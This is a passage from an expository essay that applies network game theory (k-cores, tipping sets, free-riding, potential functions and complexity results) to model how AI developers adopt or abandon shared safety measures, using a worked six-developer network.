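When all developers have the same threshold *k* ≥ 1, the structure of the network determines whether any adoption can last. The *k-core* is the largest group in which every member has at least *k* neighbours inside the group. Repeatedly removing developers with fewer than *k* remaining neighbours, until none are left to remove, produces the *k*-core. This removal process is the same as the run that starts with everybody adopting.

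A stable state with at least one adopter exists exactly when the *k*-core is not empty. If the core is not empty, adoption by its members alone is stable, because each member has at least *k* adopting neighbours and any outsider with *k* neighbours in the core would already belong to it. Conversely, the adopters in any stable state each have at least *k* adopting neighbours, so they all belong to the core.

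Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used this connection in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* to find stable states quickly. Their theorem that the adopters form a *k*-core is slightly too strong if the core means the largest such group. For example, in two separate triangles with a threshold of two, one triangle can adopt without the other, although the core contains both.

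In the six-developer network, the 2-core is the whole network, because every developer has at least two neighbours. The 3-core is empty, because X, Y and Z can never have three adopting neighbours, and removing them leaves P, Q and R with only two neighbours each. With a threshold of three, the only stable state is therefore the one in which nobody adopts, even though P, Q and R each have four neighbours in the full network. An analyst who checked only whether the large developers had enough neighbours would miss this.

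### Where a spread stops

*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) provides the counterpart of the *k*-core for thresholds that are shares of a developer's neighbours. Morris calls a group *p*-cohesive if every member has at least a share *p* of its neighbours inside the group. Suppose developers adopt when at least a share *q* of their neighbours have adopted. A group of non-adopters that is more than (1 − *q*)-cohesive will then stop a spread, because less than a share *q* of each member's neighbours will have adopted as long as the rest of the group does not adopt.

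Only such a group can stop the spread of a practice from committed adopters, meaning developers that adopt regardless of what others do. When the spread stops, less than a share *q* of each non-adopter's neighbours have adopted, so the non-adopters form such a group. *Optimal targeting in super-modular games* (Como, Durand and Fagnani, 2020) gives the condition for finite networks, whereas Morris assumed an infinite population for convenience.

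Suppose the share of adopting neighbours needed in the six-developer network is 60%. A large developer then needs three of its four neighbours, and a small one needs both. If P and Q commit to adopting, X joins, and then the spread stops. R, Y and Z each have half of their neighbours inside their own group of three, which is more than the 40% needed to hold out. If any one of them also committed, the other two would join.

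Morris also proved that in an infinite population, a measure can never spread from a finite group to everyone if each player needs more than half of its neighbours to adopt first. Each newcomer then has more links to earlier adopters than to non-adopters, so each adoption reduces the number of links between the two groups. That number cannot fall below zero, so the spread must end. For the same reason, when the threshold is above one half, a committed group in a finite network can bring in at most as many developers as it has links to outsiders. P and Q have six such links, so the limit allows all four other developers to join, but only X does.

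The arrangement of links can stop a measure from spreading even at much lower thresholds. In one of Morris's examples, the players form a chain of regions with *m* players each. Each player is linked to everyone else in their region and to one player in each of the two neighbouring regions, which makes *m* + 1 links. When one region has fully adopted, a player in the next region therefore sees only one adopter among *m* + 1 neighbours. With three players per region, the measure crosses the border only if players will adopt once a quarter of their neighbours have. If AI developers mostly watch rivals in their own country, a measure could similarly become universal in one country without reaching the next.

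### Tipping and seeding

Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, study which players could move everyone else from no adoption to full adoption. They call a group a *tipping set* if universal adoption is the only stable state left once the group's members commit to adopting. Their main example is airline security. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. In their account, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 started in Malta and was transferred to the plane at Heathrow.

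In their model, one airline's screening makes another's more worthwhile. Suppose that an airline without screening has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, that the loss would be 100, and that screening costs 17. (The probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple.) If the other airline screens, screening prevents an expected loss of 20, for a net gain of 3. If the other airline does not screen and has a 30% chance of passing on a bomb, then in 30% of the cases where screening stops a bomb, the plane is destroyed anyway by one from the other airline. Screening then prevents an expected loss of only 14, for a net loss of 3. Each airline is therefore a follower with a threshold of one, and if either commits to screening, the other will screen too.

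With more players, whether adoption spreads depends on which of them commit. Heal and Kunreuther assume that a player's adoption raises every other player's gain from adopting by the same amount, regardless of who else has adopted. The smallest tipping set then consists of the players with the largest effects, added from largest to smallest until their combined effect outweighs what the others would lose by adopting alone.

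In the six-developer network with a threshold of two, one committed adopter leads nobody else to adopt, because every other developer sees at most one adopter. Any two committed adopters, even two small ones, lead everyone to adopt. For example, if X and Y commit, Q sees both and adopts, P then sees Q and X and adopts, R sees P, Q and Y and adopts, and finally Z adopts. The position of the committed developer matters more if the threshold is half of a developer's neighbours. P alone then leads everyone to adopt, because it makes up half the neighbours of both X and Z, and once X has adopted, two of Q's four neighbours are adopters. If X alone commits, nobody else adopts, because X is only a quarter of the neighbours of P and Q.

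The best choice of developers to commit first depends on their thresholds as well as their influence. Suppose four developers are all linked to one another, two eager ones with a threshold of one and two reluctant ones with a threshold of three. If an eager developer commits, the other eager one joins and the spread stops at two. If a reluctant developer commits, both eager ones join, and the remaining reluctant one then sees three adopters and joins. Como and colleagues proved that, when everyone is linked to everyone, committing the players with the highest thresholds always gives a smallest possible tipping set.

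The smallest set of commitments in that result may not be the cheapest, because reluctant companies could be expensive to persuade. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, found that in their model the smallest coalition that can tip the outcome is also the cheapest. I would not expect this to hold for AI developers whose thresholds and costs differ widely.

Como and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tipping set of a given size exists is NP-complete in general networks. Testing a particular set is easy, since an analyst only has to fix its members at 1, let the others join, and see whether everyone does. With sixty developers, testing a set of five takes at most 1,540 checks of a developer's best choice, but there are about 5.5 million such sets. Choosing developers one at a time, most effective first, is unreliable. In the six-developer network with a threshold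 of two, no developer's commitment alone leads another to adopt, so the first step gives no basis for choosing among them. With six developers, an analyst can test every set.

A seed has to commit unconditionally, because a company that promises to adopt only if its rivals do cannot start the spread when nobody has adopted yet. The commitment can be temporary if full adoption is stable without it. With a threshold of two, P and Q could commit only until the others join, because afterwards both would want to stay. A government could secure such a commitment with a temporary subsidy or rule, and Heal and Kunreuther mention both payments and regulation as ways to get a tipping set to adopt.

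### Unravelling from one defector

Followers can also copy one another in leaving. Suppose each developer in the six-developer network adopts only if *all* its neighbours do, a rule like the one implied by a strict reading of some company clauses. Universal adoption is stable, but if X, a small developer, drops the measure for good, its neighbours P and Q leave in the first round. R, Y and Z have no link to X, but each has P or Q as a neighbour, so they leave in the second round and no adopters remain.

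Lower thresholds limit the damage, as the table shows for networks that start with everybody adopting.

| Threshold | If X leaves for good | If P leaves for good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The other five stay | The other five stay |
| 2 | The other five stay | X and Z leave; Q, R and Y stay |
| All neighbours | Everyone leaves | Everyone leaves |

To test how fragile a measure is, an analyst can make each developer in turn a permanent non-adopter and repeat the run with everyone else adopting at the start. The result depends heavily on the thresholds, so it is worth varying any that are uncertain. A rule that lets a company abandon a safeguard when one rival lacks it is much more dangerous to the network than a rule that lets it do so only when most rivals lack it, even though both give increasing patterns.

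Guaranteeing that some members will stay can stop the unravelling. In *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks*, Bhawalkar, Kleinberg and colleagues study users who stay on a social network only while enough of their friends do, and ask which few users to "anchor" so that as many as possible remain. *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks Gets Harder* (2013) describes anchors as members who stay whatever their payoff, for example because they receive extra incentives or discounts.

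Anchors can sustain a measure that would otherwise collapse. Without them, the six-developer network has no stable state with any adopters when the threshold is three. But suppose all six have adopted and someone guarantees that two small developers, X and Y, will keep the measure. Z drops it because it has only two neighbours. The three large developers keep it because each still has at least three adopting neighbours: P has Q, R and X; Q has P, R, X and Y; and R has P, Q and Y.

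If nobody else had adopted yet, the same guarantees would not persuade P, Q or R to join, because Q would have only two adopting neighbours and P and R one each. The guarantees would also have to be permanent. X and Y never have enough neighbours to want the measure for themselves, and if either left, the three large developers would follow. It may therefore take less support to keep a measure than to introduce it, but a funder trying to save one should check whether the support can ever end.

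## When adopting neighbours make adoption less necessary

Now suppose that every pattern is decreasing, so each developer adopts only while few enough of its neighbours do. A stable state still always exists on a network with two-way, equal links, but the argument used for followers does not prove it. That argument relies on a new adopter never giving an earlier one a reason to stop. Among free-riders, a new adopter may give an earlier one a reason to stop, which may in turn lead another developer to adopt.

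Bramoullé and Kranton had already covered the pattern 1 0 0 0 0. Gilboa and Nisan added 1 1 0 0 0 but left longer runs of ones open. Klimm and Stahlberg settled the question for every decreasing pattern, including networks where each developer has a different pattern.

### Why the switching ends

In this section, *k* is the number of ones at the start of a developer's pattern, so 1 0 0 0 0 has *k* = 1 and 1 1 0 0 0 has *k* = 2. The developer wants to adopt when fewer than *k* of its neighbours adopt, and to stay out when *k* or more do.

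Klimm and Stahlberg express this choice as a comparison of two costs. Adopting costs a developer 1 for each adopting neighbour, and staying out costs a fixed *k* − ½. The cheaper option is always the best response, and the half rules out ties. These costs turn the adoption game into a *congestion game*, in which players choose resources, such as roads, that cost more when more players use them. Here the links play the part of roads. An adopter uses all its links, and a link costs its users something only if the developers at both ends use it. Every congestion game has a potential, and in this one it is

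potential = number of links between adopters + sum of (*k* − ½) over all non-adopters

The potential falls by at least ½ whenever a developer joins or leaves. Joining adds *j* links to the potential and subtracts *k* − ½, and *j* is at most *k* − 1. Leaving subtracts *j* links and adds *k* − ½, and *j* is then at least *k*.

The paper's printed formula mistakenly attaches the second term to adopters. If *k* = 1 for every developer, the first to join an empty network would raise the printed quantity from 0 to ½, even though joining is its best response. The theorem is unaffected, because the congestion game in one of the paper's earlier proofs attaches *k* − ½ to staying out, as the formula here does.

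If every *k* is at least 1, the potential of a network of *n* developers lies between 0 and 2*n*². Each switch lowers the potential by at least ½, so the developers reach a stable state after at most 4*n*² switches, regardless of where they start or the order in which they move. Developers that never adopt (*k* = 0) lower the bottom of the range slightly but do not change the argument.

### Who ends up adopting

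The pattern 1 0 0 0 0 defines the *best-shot game*, so called because only the largest contribution in a neighbourhood counts. The game could apply to a published test for dangerous capabilities that any neighbour can reuse in full. A state is stable if no two adopters are neighbours and every non-adopter has at least one adopting neighbour. The six-developer network has four such states: {X, Y, Z}, {P, Y}, {Q, Z} and {R, X}.

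The order of moves determines which one the developers reach. The table compares two orders, P, Q, R, X, Y, Z and X, Y, Z, P, Q, R, when all the developers start as adopters.

| Switch | Large developers move first | Potential | Small developers move first | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All six adopt | 9 | All six adopt | 9 |
| 1 | P leaves | 5.5 | X leaves | 7.5 |
| 2 | Q leaves | 3 | Y leaves | 6 |
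| 3 | R leaves | 1.5 | Z leaves | 4.5 |
| 4 | | | P leaves | 3 |
| 5 | | | Q leaves | 2.5 |
| 6 | | | X rejoins | 2 |

In the first case, the three small developers adopt the measure and the large ones use the results. In the second, R ends up adopting it because it moves last, and X has to readopt it because both its neighbours have dropped it. If the developers take turns in a fixed order, repeating it until nobody wants to switch, 270 of the 720 possible orders lead from universal adoption to {X, Y, Z}, and 150 lead to each of the other three states.

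Moving early helps a developer that wants to drop a measure, but it hurts a developer when nobody has adopted yet. If P moves first in that case, it adopts and bears the cost, and its four neighbours then have no reason to join. A developer that foresaw this would wait for another to go first, but best-response dynamics don't allow for waiting of this kind.

Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2021) proved in *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* that best-shot games settle within two rounds from any starting point if every player moves once per round. After the first round, no two adopters are neighbours, because whichever moved later would have seen the other adopting and stayed out. In the second round, no adopter leaves, and any player without an adopting neighbour joins.

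Other free-riders can take longer to settle. In the minority game, which Hirvonen and colleagues also studied, players want to do the opposite of most of their neighbours, so a player with three neighbours follows the pattern 1 1 0 0. If all players start with the same choice, the number of rounds they need to settle in the worst case grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of players. Logarithmic growth is still slow and hardly matters for a few dozen companies.

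The stable states of a best-shot game can differ greatly in how many players adopt. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2010) lists all 128 stable states of a random network in which 20 players had four neighbours each. The number of adopters ranged from four to eight, and most states had six or seven. In another network of 20 players, with the same average number of links but a few much better connected players, the range was four to twelve.

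Finding the stable state with the fewest adopters is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore propose that a planner pay one non-adopter at a time to adopt, let the others respond, and usually keep the result only if it has fewer adopters than before. In the six-developer network, if X, Y and Z are the adopters, paying P to adopt leads X and Z to drop the measure, leaving only P and Y. P then has no adopting neighbour, so it keeps the measure even if the payments stop. Repeating such steps eventually reaches the stable state with the fewest adopters, but it can take extremely long.

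Fewer adopters are better only if one developer's work fully serves its neighbours. If each additional adopter gives the public more protection, a planner would prefer the stable state with the most adopters. Finding that state is also NP-hard.

The number of leading ones also changes who adopts. The next table lists every stable state of the six-developer network when all developers have the same *k*.

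| *k* | Pattern of a large developer | Stable states | Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 | {X, Y, Z}, {P, Y}, {Q, Z}, {R, X} | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 0 | {X, Y, Z} | 3 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 0 | X, Y, Z and any one large developer | 4 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 0 | X, Y, Z and any two large developers | 5 |

With *k* = 2, there is only one stable state, so the order of moves no longer matters. A large developer's two small neighbours each have too few other adopting neighbours to stay out, so they both adopt and the large developer stops. In this network, free-riding tends to leave adoption to the small developers, which have fewer neighbours to rely on.

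### Links of unequal strength

Suppose some neighbours matter more than others, so a developer adds up the weights of its links to adopters instead of counting the links. Klimm and Stahlberg's proof still works if each weight is a whole number and is the same in both directions. The potential now includes the total weight of the links between adopters, and every switch still lowers it by at least ½. So a stable state exists, and developers reach one by switching one at a time.

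Reaching a stable state may take a very long time, however. A weight such as 2⁵⁰ can be written in only sixteen digits, but it can make the starting potential enormous compared with the guaranteed fall of ½ per switch. Klimm and Stahlberg proved that finding a stable state in such a network is *PLS-complete*. PLS (polynomial local search) is a class of problems in which every candidate solution has a score and the task is to find a candidate that no small change can improve. The score must be quick to compute, and the possible changes must be quick to check. In the adoption game, the candidates are the states, the score is the potential, and a small change is a switch by one developer.

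A PLS problem always has a solution, because the score cannot improve forever, so the difficulty is finding it. In the NP-complete problems in adoption games, the task is to decide whether a stable state exists at all. A quick method for any PLS-complete problem would give a quick method for every problem in PLS, and nobody knows one.

The hard cases depend on very large weights, which an analyst has little reason to use. If sixty developers are all linked to one another and each link has a weight from 1 to 10, the potential guarantees a stable state within about 106,000 switches, which a computer can run through almost instantly. Estimates of how much one AI company cares about another are unlikely to justify a scale finer than that.

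Links can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. A large company's published tests may matter a lot to a small one, which has little to offer in return. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, showed that some of these networks still settle because rescaling the players' efforts makes the links equal in both directions. They studied efforts of any size, but the same idea works for yes-or-no adoption, because a developer's choices stay the same when all its weights and the total at which it stops adopting are multiplied by the same positive number.

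Suppose each developer weighs a neighbour by that neighbour's size. If P is three times as large as X, then X gives P a weight of 3, and P gives X a weight of 1. Multiplying P's numbers by 3 and X's by 1 gives the link a weight of 3 in both directions. Multiplying each developer's numbers by that developer's size makes every link in the network equal in both directions, so the network has a potential and always settles.

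More generally, the rescaling works if every link runs both ways and, around each loop, the product of the weights is the same in both directions. An analyst can check this before assuming that unequal links are a problem.

### One-way links

Rescaling cannot help when one developer watches another that does not watch it back. For example, among the three developers from the first section, B watches A, C watches B and A watches C. Each adopts only if the one it watches does not, so no stable state exists.

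If only A has adopted at first, C joins because B has not adopted, and then A leaves because C has. C is now the only adopter. Next B joins and C leaves, then A joins and B leaves. A is again the only adopter, and the cycle repeats. As with followers, the potential does not rule out such cycles when links are one-way.

Whether a ring prevents a stable state depends on its length and on the other links in the network. A ring of four has a stable state in which every second developer adopts. The ring of three also gains one if A starts to watch B as well as C. B can then be the only adopter, because A and C both watch B and so don't adopt, while B watches only A, which has not adopted.

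One-way links can also change which developers adopt while still leaving stable states. Suppose that in the six-developer network the small developers watch the large ones, but the large ones, P, Q and R, watch only each other. With the pattern 1 0 0 0 0, {X, Y, Z} is no longer stable, because the large developers would see no adopters and want to adopt. The other three states remain stable, and exactly one large developer adopts in each. If P, Q and R instead watched each other in a one-way ring, there would be no stable state, whatever the small developers did.

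If the one-way links in a network never form a loop, the network always settles. Developers that watch nobody choose first, then those that watch only them, and so on down the hierarchy. An analyst can therefore concentrate on the loops.

It is hard, in general, to tell whether a network with loops has a stable state. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2021) proves that the problem is NP-complete for the best-shot game on networks where links can run one way. The proof builds a network that has a stable state exactly when a given logical formula has a solution. Each variable is represented by a pair of players linked both ways, because exactly one of the two must adopt, and a chain of one-way links carries that choice to the rest of the network. Each condition in the formula has its own ring of three players, which settles only if one of them watches an outside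 player who adopts. The whole network is stable only if the variable choices settle every ring at once.

They then extended the result to every pattern that all players could share except three kinds, for which the question is easy. Nobody adopting is stable if the pattern begins with 0, and everybody adopting is stable if it contains only ones. The third kind is the pattern 1 0 1 0 and so on without end, which turns the problem into a set of equations about odd and even numbers. The question is NP-complete for every other pattern, including every decreasing pattern that contains both a 1 and a 0.

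In two-way networks, by contrast, the answer for decreasing patterns is always yes. When links can be one-way, the problem remains difficult even if each player watches at most three others and at most three watch it. However, Papadimitriou and Peng found quick methods for networks that are close to a tree, meaning that they have few overlapping loops.

The direction of each link between AI developers may therefore deserve more attention than its exact strength. Even when test results are public, a leading company may have no use for those of a company far behind it.

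### Limits on how many neighbours an adopter can help

Other developers can easily copy a published test, but a team that helps them run it can serve only a few at a time. In *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing*, Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025) studied one-way networks in which each adopter chooses a limited number of neighbours to share with, and the neighbours it doesn't choose get no benefit from it. With this limit, counting adopting neighbours is not enough in the adoption game, because it also matters whom each adopter helps.

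If each adopter can help only one neighbour, deciding whether a stable state exists is NP-complete in general, but it can be done quickly when every player can reach every other by following the one-way links. If adopters can help two or more neighbours, the problem is NP-complete even in these networks. Letting adopters help more neighbours therefore makes the network harder to analyse, although it may reduce the number of adopters needed.

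Deligkas and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee a stable state when the limit is one. Two are easy to check: the one-way links form no loops, or the players fall into two groups with links only between the groups. They note that two-way networks have a stable state under any such limit, and that it is quick to find.

Even when a stable state exists, it can have more adopters than are needed to serve everybody. With a limit of one, the stable state with the fewest adopters has no more than the minimum needed, but the one with the most can have up to twice that minimum. With a limit of two, even the stable state with the fewest adopters can have about twice the minimum, and the one with the most can have up to three times the minimum. A coordinator who could tell developers whom to help would be more useful when the limit is two.

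### Adoption as a matter of degree

Many safety measures are not a matter of yes or no. A company can test some of its models, or test all of them superficially. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, studied how long free-riders take to settle when each can choose any level of effort from 0 to 1. In their model, a player's best effort is

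1 − *δ* × (total effort of its neighbours), or 0 if this is negative

The number *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's effort replaces a player's own. With *δ* = 0.9, one unit of a neighbour's effort replaces 0.9 units of the player's own. The links are two-way and equally strong, and at each step a randomly chosen player updates its effort.

These games also have a potential, but a move may change it by only a tiny amount, so the potential no longer limits the number of steps. For two linked players, the stable effort is 1/(1 + *δ*) each. When the players take turns, each move multiplies the distance from that level by *δ*. Reducing an initial error to a thousandth takes about 10 moves when *δ* = 0.5 but almost 700 when *δ* = 0.99. In larger networks, similar slowdowns occur near certain critical values of *δ*, which depend on the links among the players that are still active.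 Just below such a value, the players approach a stable state slowly, and just above it, they may take a long time to move away from a state that is no longer stable.

Misiak and Dziubiński found another, less obvious cause of delay. It can occur with five players in a line when *δ* is close to 1 and the second and fourth players are active at first. The pair at each end gradually moves towards an even split of effort, while the middle player does nothing because its neighbours provide enough. As the pairs near that split, the neighbours' combined effort drops just below what the middle player needs. The middle player then becomes active, its neighbours cut back, and the network moves to a state where the first, third and fifth players make all the effort.

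They call this a *reshuffle*. In 10,000 simulated runs of the five-player line, 20.89% converged slowly in this way. One reshuffle can set off another, and for any *δ* between about 0.618 and 1, they constructed networks whose expected time to reach the final set of active players is arbitrarily long. These networks were designed to be slow, but chains of reshuffles also occurred in simulations of random networks of 100 players.

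In the yes-or-no game, the same line of five is stable when only the second and fourth players adopt. An analyst who recorded only whether each company tested could therefore conclude that the pattern was stable while the amounts of testing were still gradually shifting towards a different arrangement.

Allowing partial effort can also remove stable states. In the six-developer network, {P, Y} is stable when developers must adopt fully or not at all, but not when they can choose partial effort and *δ* = 0.9. If P and Y start at full effort and the others at zero, X and Z each receive only 0.9 from P, so they add 0.1 of their own, and P then cuts its effort to 0.82. As the two sides keep adjusting in turn, P's effort falls to 0.53, then 0.06, then zero, while X and Z rise to full effort.

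For any *δ* between about 0.618 and 1, Misiak and Dziubiński's conditions leave {X, Y, Z} as the only stable outcome in this network. The small developers then do all the work, whatever the order of moves. An analyst forecasting who will provide a shared safety measure therefore needs to know whether companies can do part of the work and how fully one company's work replaces another's.

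## When the response to neighbours rises and falls

A developer with a non-monotone pattern follows its neighbours at some numbers of adopting neighbours and free-rides on them at others. Neither potential above covers this case. The potential for followers falls when a link between two adopters appears, and the potential for free-riders rises. With a non-monotone pattern, the same link can encourage adoption in one state and discourage it in another. Developers may then keep switching forever, and a stable state may not exist.

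### A network that never settles

Suppose all six developers in the worked example have the pattern 1 0 1 0 0, so each adopts when either none or exactly two of its neighbours adopt. A developer might adopt alone to stand out, lose interest once one neighbour adopts, and return when three companies can share the cost of a joint scheme that does not need a fourth. The pattern is stylised, and none of the published company rules discussed above implies it. It is useful here because it is short and the proof that no outcome is stable takes only a few lines.

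The small developer X has two large neighbours, P and Q. X adopts if both or neither of them adopt, and stays out if only one does. In a stable state, a small developer therefore adopts exactly when its two large neighbours make the same choice.

Suppose the large developer P has not adopted. If Q has adopted, P and Q differ, so X does not adopt. If Q has not adopted, P and Q agree, so X adopts. Exactly one of Q and X therefore adopts, and by the same argument so does exactly one of R and Z. P then has two adopting neighbours and wants to adopt, so the state is not stable. The same reasoning applies to Q and R, so all three large developers must adopt in any stable state. But then X, Y and Z adopt too, which gives each large developer four adopting neighbours. All three then want to drop the practice, so no stable state exists.

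Best-response dynamics stop only at a stable state, so these developers keep switching whatever order they move in. The table shows what happens when no developer has adopted the practice at first and they take turns in the order P, Q, R, X, Y, Z.

| Pass | Switches, in order | Adopters after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P joins, Y joins | P, Y |
| 2 | Q joins, X joins, Y leaves | P, Q, X |
| 3 | R joins, Y joins, Z joins | all six |
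| 4 | P leaves, Q leaves, Y leaves, Z leaves | R, X |
| 5 | P joins, R leaves, X leaves, Y joins | P, Y |

The fifth pass ends where the first did, so the last four passes repeat forever, with 14 switches in each cycle. After the third pass, all six developers have adopted the measure, but by the end of the fourth, four have abandoned it, although nothing outside the network has changed. The network also looks almost settled after the second pass, when only R wants to switch, but the cycle continues.

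### Small changes that restore a stable state

This result depends on the exact pattern and links in the example. If the last entry of the pattern were 1 instead of 0, universal adoption would be stable, because each developer has two or four neighbours and would adopt if either number adopted. Removing any one of the nine links also creates a stable state. Without the link between X and Q, the adopters can be Q, R, X and Y. Without the link between P and Q, they can be P, R and Z. Every other link is equivalent by symmetry to one of these two. An analyst who finds no stable state should therefore repeat the check with each doubtful link removed in turn.

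This network still has no stable state if any single developer commits to adopting, but it does have one if any single developer commits to *not* adopting. For example, when P rules the measure out for good, adoption by Q, R and Y is stable, and when X does so, adoption by R alone is stable. Among followers, a committed adopter could only help the measure spread. Here the commitment that ends the switching is a refusal, which may leave only one adopter, so a planner would have to decide how much a settled outcome matters.

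Many other networks with the pattern 1 0 1 0 0 have stable states. In a ring of any size, universal adoption is stable because each developer has exactly two adopting neighbours. In a line, universal adoption is not stable because the developers at the ends have only one neighbour each, but Gilboa shows that some other arrangement always is. In a line of four, for example, it is stable for only the two end developers to adopt. If every developer is linked to every other, it is stable for exactly one to adopt. This last case may be the closest to a handful of leading companies that all watch one another.

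Even where a stable state exists, the developers may never reach it. In a ring of four developers, A, B, C and D, the only stable state is the one in which all adopt. If nobody has adopted at first and they take turns in alphabetical order, A, C and D are adopters after the first pass. If B moved next, it would join and the network would settle. But A moves next, and it leaves because only one of its neighbours has adopted. After seven more passes, the same three are adopters again, so the cycle repeats and the network never reaches universal adoption.

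Not every non-monotone pattern causes trouble on the six-developer network, either. The payoffs in the second section, where a pull to follow gave way to spillovers, produced the pattern 0 1 1 1 0. This pattern gives the network four stable states: one with no adopters, and three in which everyone except one large developer adopts. A joint effort with the pattern 0 0 1 1 0 has only one stable state, in which no one adopts. If two large developers adopt, the third wants to join them. Once all three have joined, the small ones join too, which makes the effort redundant for the large ones.

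### Building a logic puzzle out of developers

Gilboa proved that deciding whether a stable state exists is NP-complete for every non-monotone pattern with finitely many ones. The proof for the pattern 1 0 1 0 0, like the proof for one-way links, turns a logic puzzle into a network that has a stable state exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The puzzle is *one-in-three satisfiability*. It consists of clauses of three statements, each of which is a variable or its negation. The task is to choose which variables are true so that exactly one statement in each clause is true. For example, take the clauses (*s*, *t*, *u*) and (not *s*, *t*, *v*). If *t* were true, the first clause would require *s* to be false, and then the second would contain two true statements. So *t* is false, and the solutions are to make only *s* and *v* true or only *u* true. This example is easy to solve, but the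 problem is NP-complete for formulas of arbitrary length.

Gilboa checks the parts of the network case by case. A shorter argument uses a structure found in all of them, which we can call an *attached pair*. This is two developers linked to each other and to some developer V, and to nobody else. Each member of the pair has two neighbours, so it adopts exactly when both of them adopt or neither does. If V stays out, exactly one member of the pair adopts, which adds one to V's count of adopting neighbours. If V adopts, either both members adopt or neither does, which adds two or zero.

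Suppose V also has exactly two other neighbours. If V is out, it counts one adopter from its pair and is content only if its total is neither zero nor two, so the other neighbours cannot include exactly one adopter. If V is in, its total must be zero or two, which again rules out exactly one adopter among the other neighbours. In a stable state, V's two other neighbours must therefore make the same choice.

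**The clause gadget.** A *gadget* is a small group of developers that enforces one logical rule. For each clause, Gilboa uses 21 developers. Three of them represent the three statements and are all linked to one another. Each statement developer L has two helpers, G and H, which are linked to L and to each other, and each helper has an attached pair. G's two other neighbours are L and H, so L and H must agree, and L and G must agree for the same reason. Both helpers therefore copy L.

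If L adopts, its helpers give it two adopting neighbours, and it cannot tolerate a third, so the other two statement developers must not adopt. If none of the three adopts, no helper does either, so each statement developer has no adopting neighbours and wants to adopt. As long as no adopter outside the gadget interferes, exactly one of the three adopts in a stable state, just as exactly one statement in a clause must be true.

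If *s* appears in one clause and "not *s*" in another, the two developers that represent them must make opposite choices. The **negation gadget** enforces this with nine developers: a gate K, four developers A, B, C and D, and two pairs, one attached to A and one to C. K is linked to both statement developers and to A and B. The remaining links are A-B, B-C, B-D and C-D.

A's pair forces K and B to agree, and C's pair forces B and D to agree, so K, B and D all make the same choice. If all three adopted, D would need its two neighbours, B and C, to agree, so C would adopt too. B would then have at least three adopting neighbours and want to leave. So K, B and D all stay out. Since D is out, B and C must differ, so C adopts. B already has C as an adopting neighbour and would join if A adopted too, so A stays out.

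The gate K now does not adopt and has no adopting neighbours inside the gadget. It remains a non-adopter only if exactly one of the two statement developers adopts, which is the rule the proof needs. Because K never adopts in a stable state, it does not add to the statement developers' counts of adopting neighbours, so it does not affect the clause gadgets.

When the same statement appears in several clauses, the **copy gadget** makes its developers choose the same way. Gilboa connects two of them through a middle developer, with a negation gadget on each side. Both must differ from the middle developer, so they match each other. The middle developer also gets one extra neighbour. Without that neighbour, it could never stay out, because it would count zero adopters.

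With these gadgets in place, every stable state of the network gives a solution to the puzzle, in which a statement is true if its developer adopts. Every solution also gives a stable state. A quick method for detecting stable states would therefore solve one-in-three satisfiability quickly.

The two-clause example above needs two clause gadgets, a copy gadget for *t* and a negation gadget for *s*, which makes 42 + 20 + 9 = 71 developers. So the hard networks in the proof are large and deliberately arranged, but no developer has more than six neighbours.

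Klimm and Stahlberg proved the same result independently, and one of their gadgets is the six-developer network, which graph theorists call the 3-sun. They link outside developers to one of the small developers, say X. The network then has a stable state if exactly one of these outsiders adopts, or if three or more do, but not if none or two do. With one adopting outsider, for example, X counts one adopter and stays out, and R can be the only adopter among the six. When there is no stable state, the six developers cycle forever, and the proof uses this to rule out clauses with no true statement.

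### Which patterns are hard

Gilboa's theorem completed a classification that Gilboa and Nisan had begun. The first pattern they proved hard was 0 1 0 0 0, in which a developer adopts only when exactly one neighbour does. Under this pattern, a ring has a stable state with at least one adopter only if the number of developers is a multiple of three. Two adopters are then followed by one non-adopter all the way round. Gilboa and Nisan then proved hardness for several large families of patterns but left 1 0 1 0 0 open.

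Gilboa extended the hardness result to the remaining patterns by translating one pattern into another. One translation replaces each developer with two copies and links each copy to both copies of every former neighbour. The two copies have identical neighbours, so they make the same choice in any stable state, and each developer has twice as many adopting neighbours as before. Developers with the pattern 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 in the doubled network therefore act like developers with 1 0 1 0 0 in the original. A quick method for the longer pattern would also solve the shorter one, which is already known to be hard.

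A second trick attaches to each developer a gadget that always supplies exactly one adopting neighbour. This raises each developer's count by one, so a developer with the pattern 1 0 0 1 0 acts as if its pattern were 0 0 1 0. That pattern begins with 0, so the proof also has to exclude the state in which none of the original developers adopts. To do this, Gilboa builds one network for each developer, forces that developer to adopt, and asks the question once per network. This is a Turing reduction, which gives a somewhat looser kind of NP-completeness than a proof that asks the question only once, but a quick method would still have the same consequences.

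The table sorts response patterns for networks in which every developer follows the same pattern and all links are two-way and equal. For each pattern, the question is whether a stable state with at least one adopter exists.

| Kind of pattern | Example | Difficulty | Established by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing, from 0 to 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 … | Quick to decide, with the *k*-core test | earlier work |
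| Decreasing, from 1 to 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 … | Always yes | Klimm and Stahlberg |
| Alternating without end | 1 0 1 0 1 0 … | Quick to decide; always yes | Papadimitriou and Peng (quick method) |
| Non-monotone, begins with 0, finitely many ones | 0 1 0 0 0 … | NP-complete | Gilboa and Nisan |
| Non-monotone, begins with 1 1, finitely many ones | 1 1 0 1 0 0 … | NP-complete | Gilboa and Nisan |
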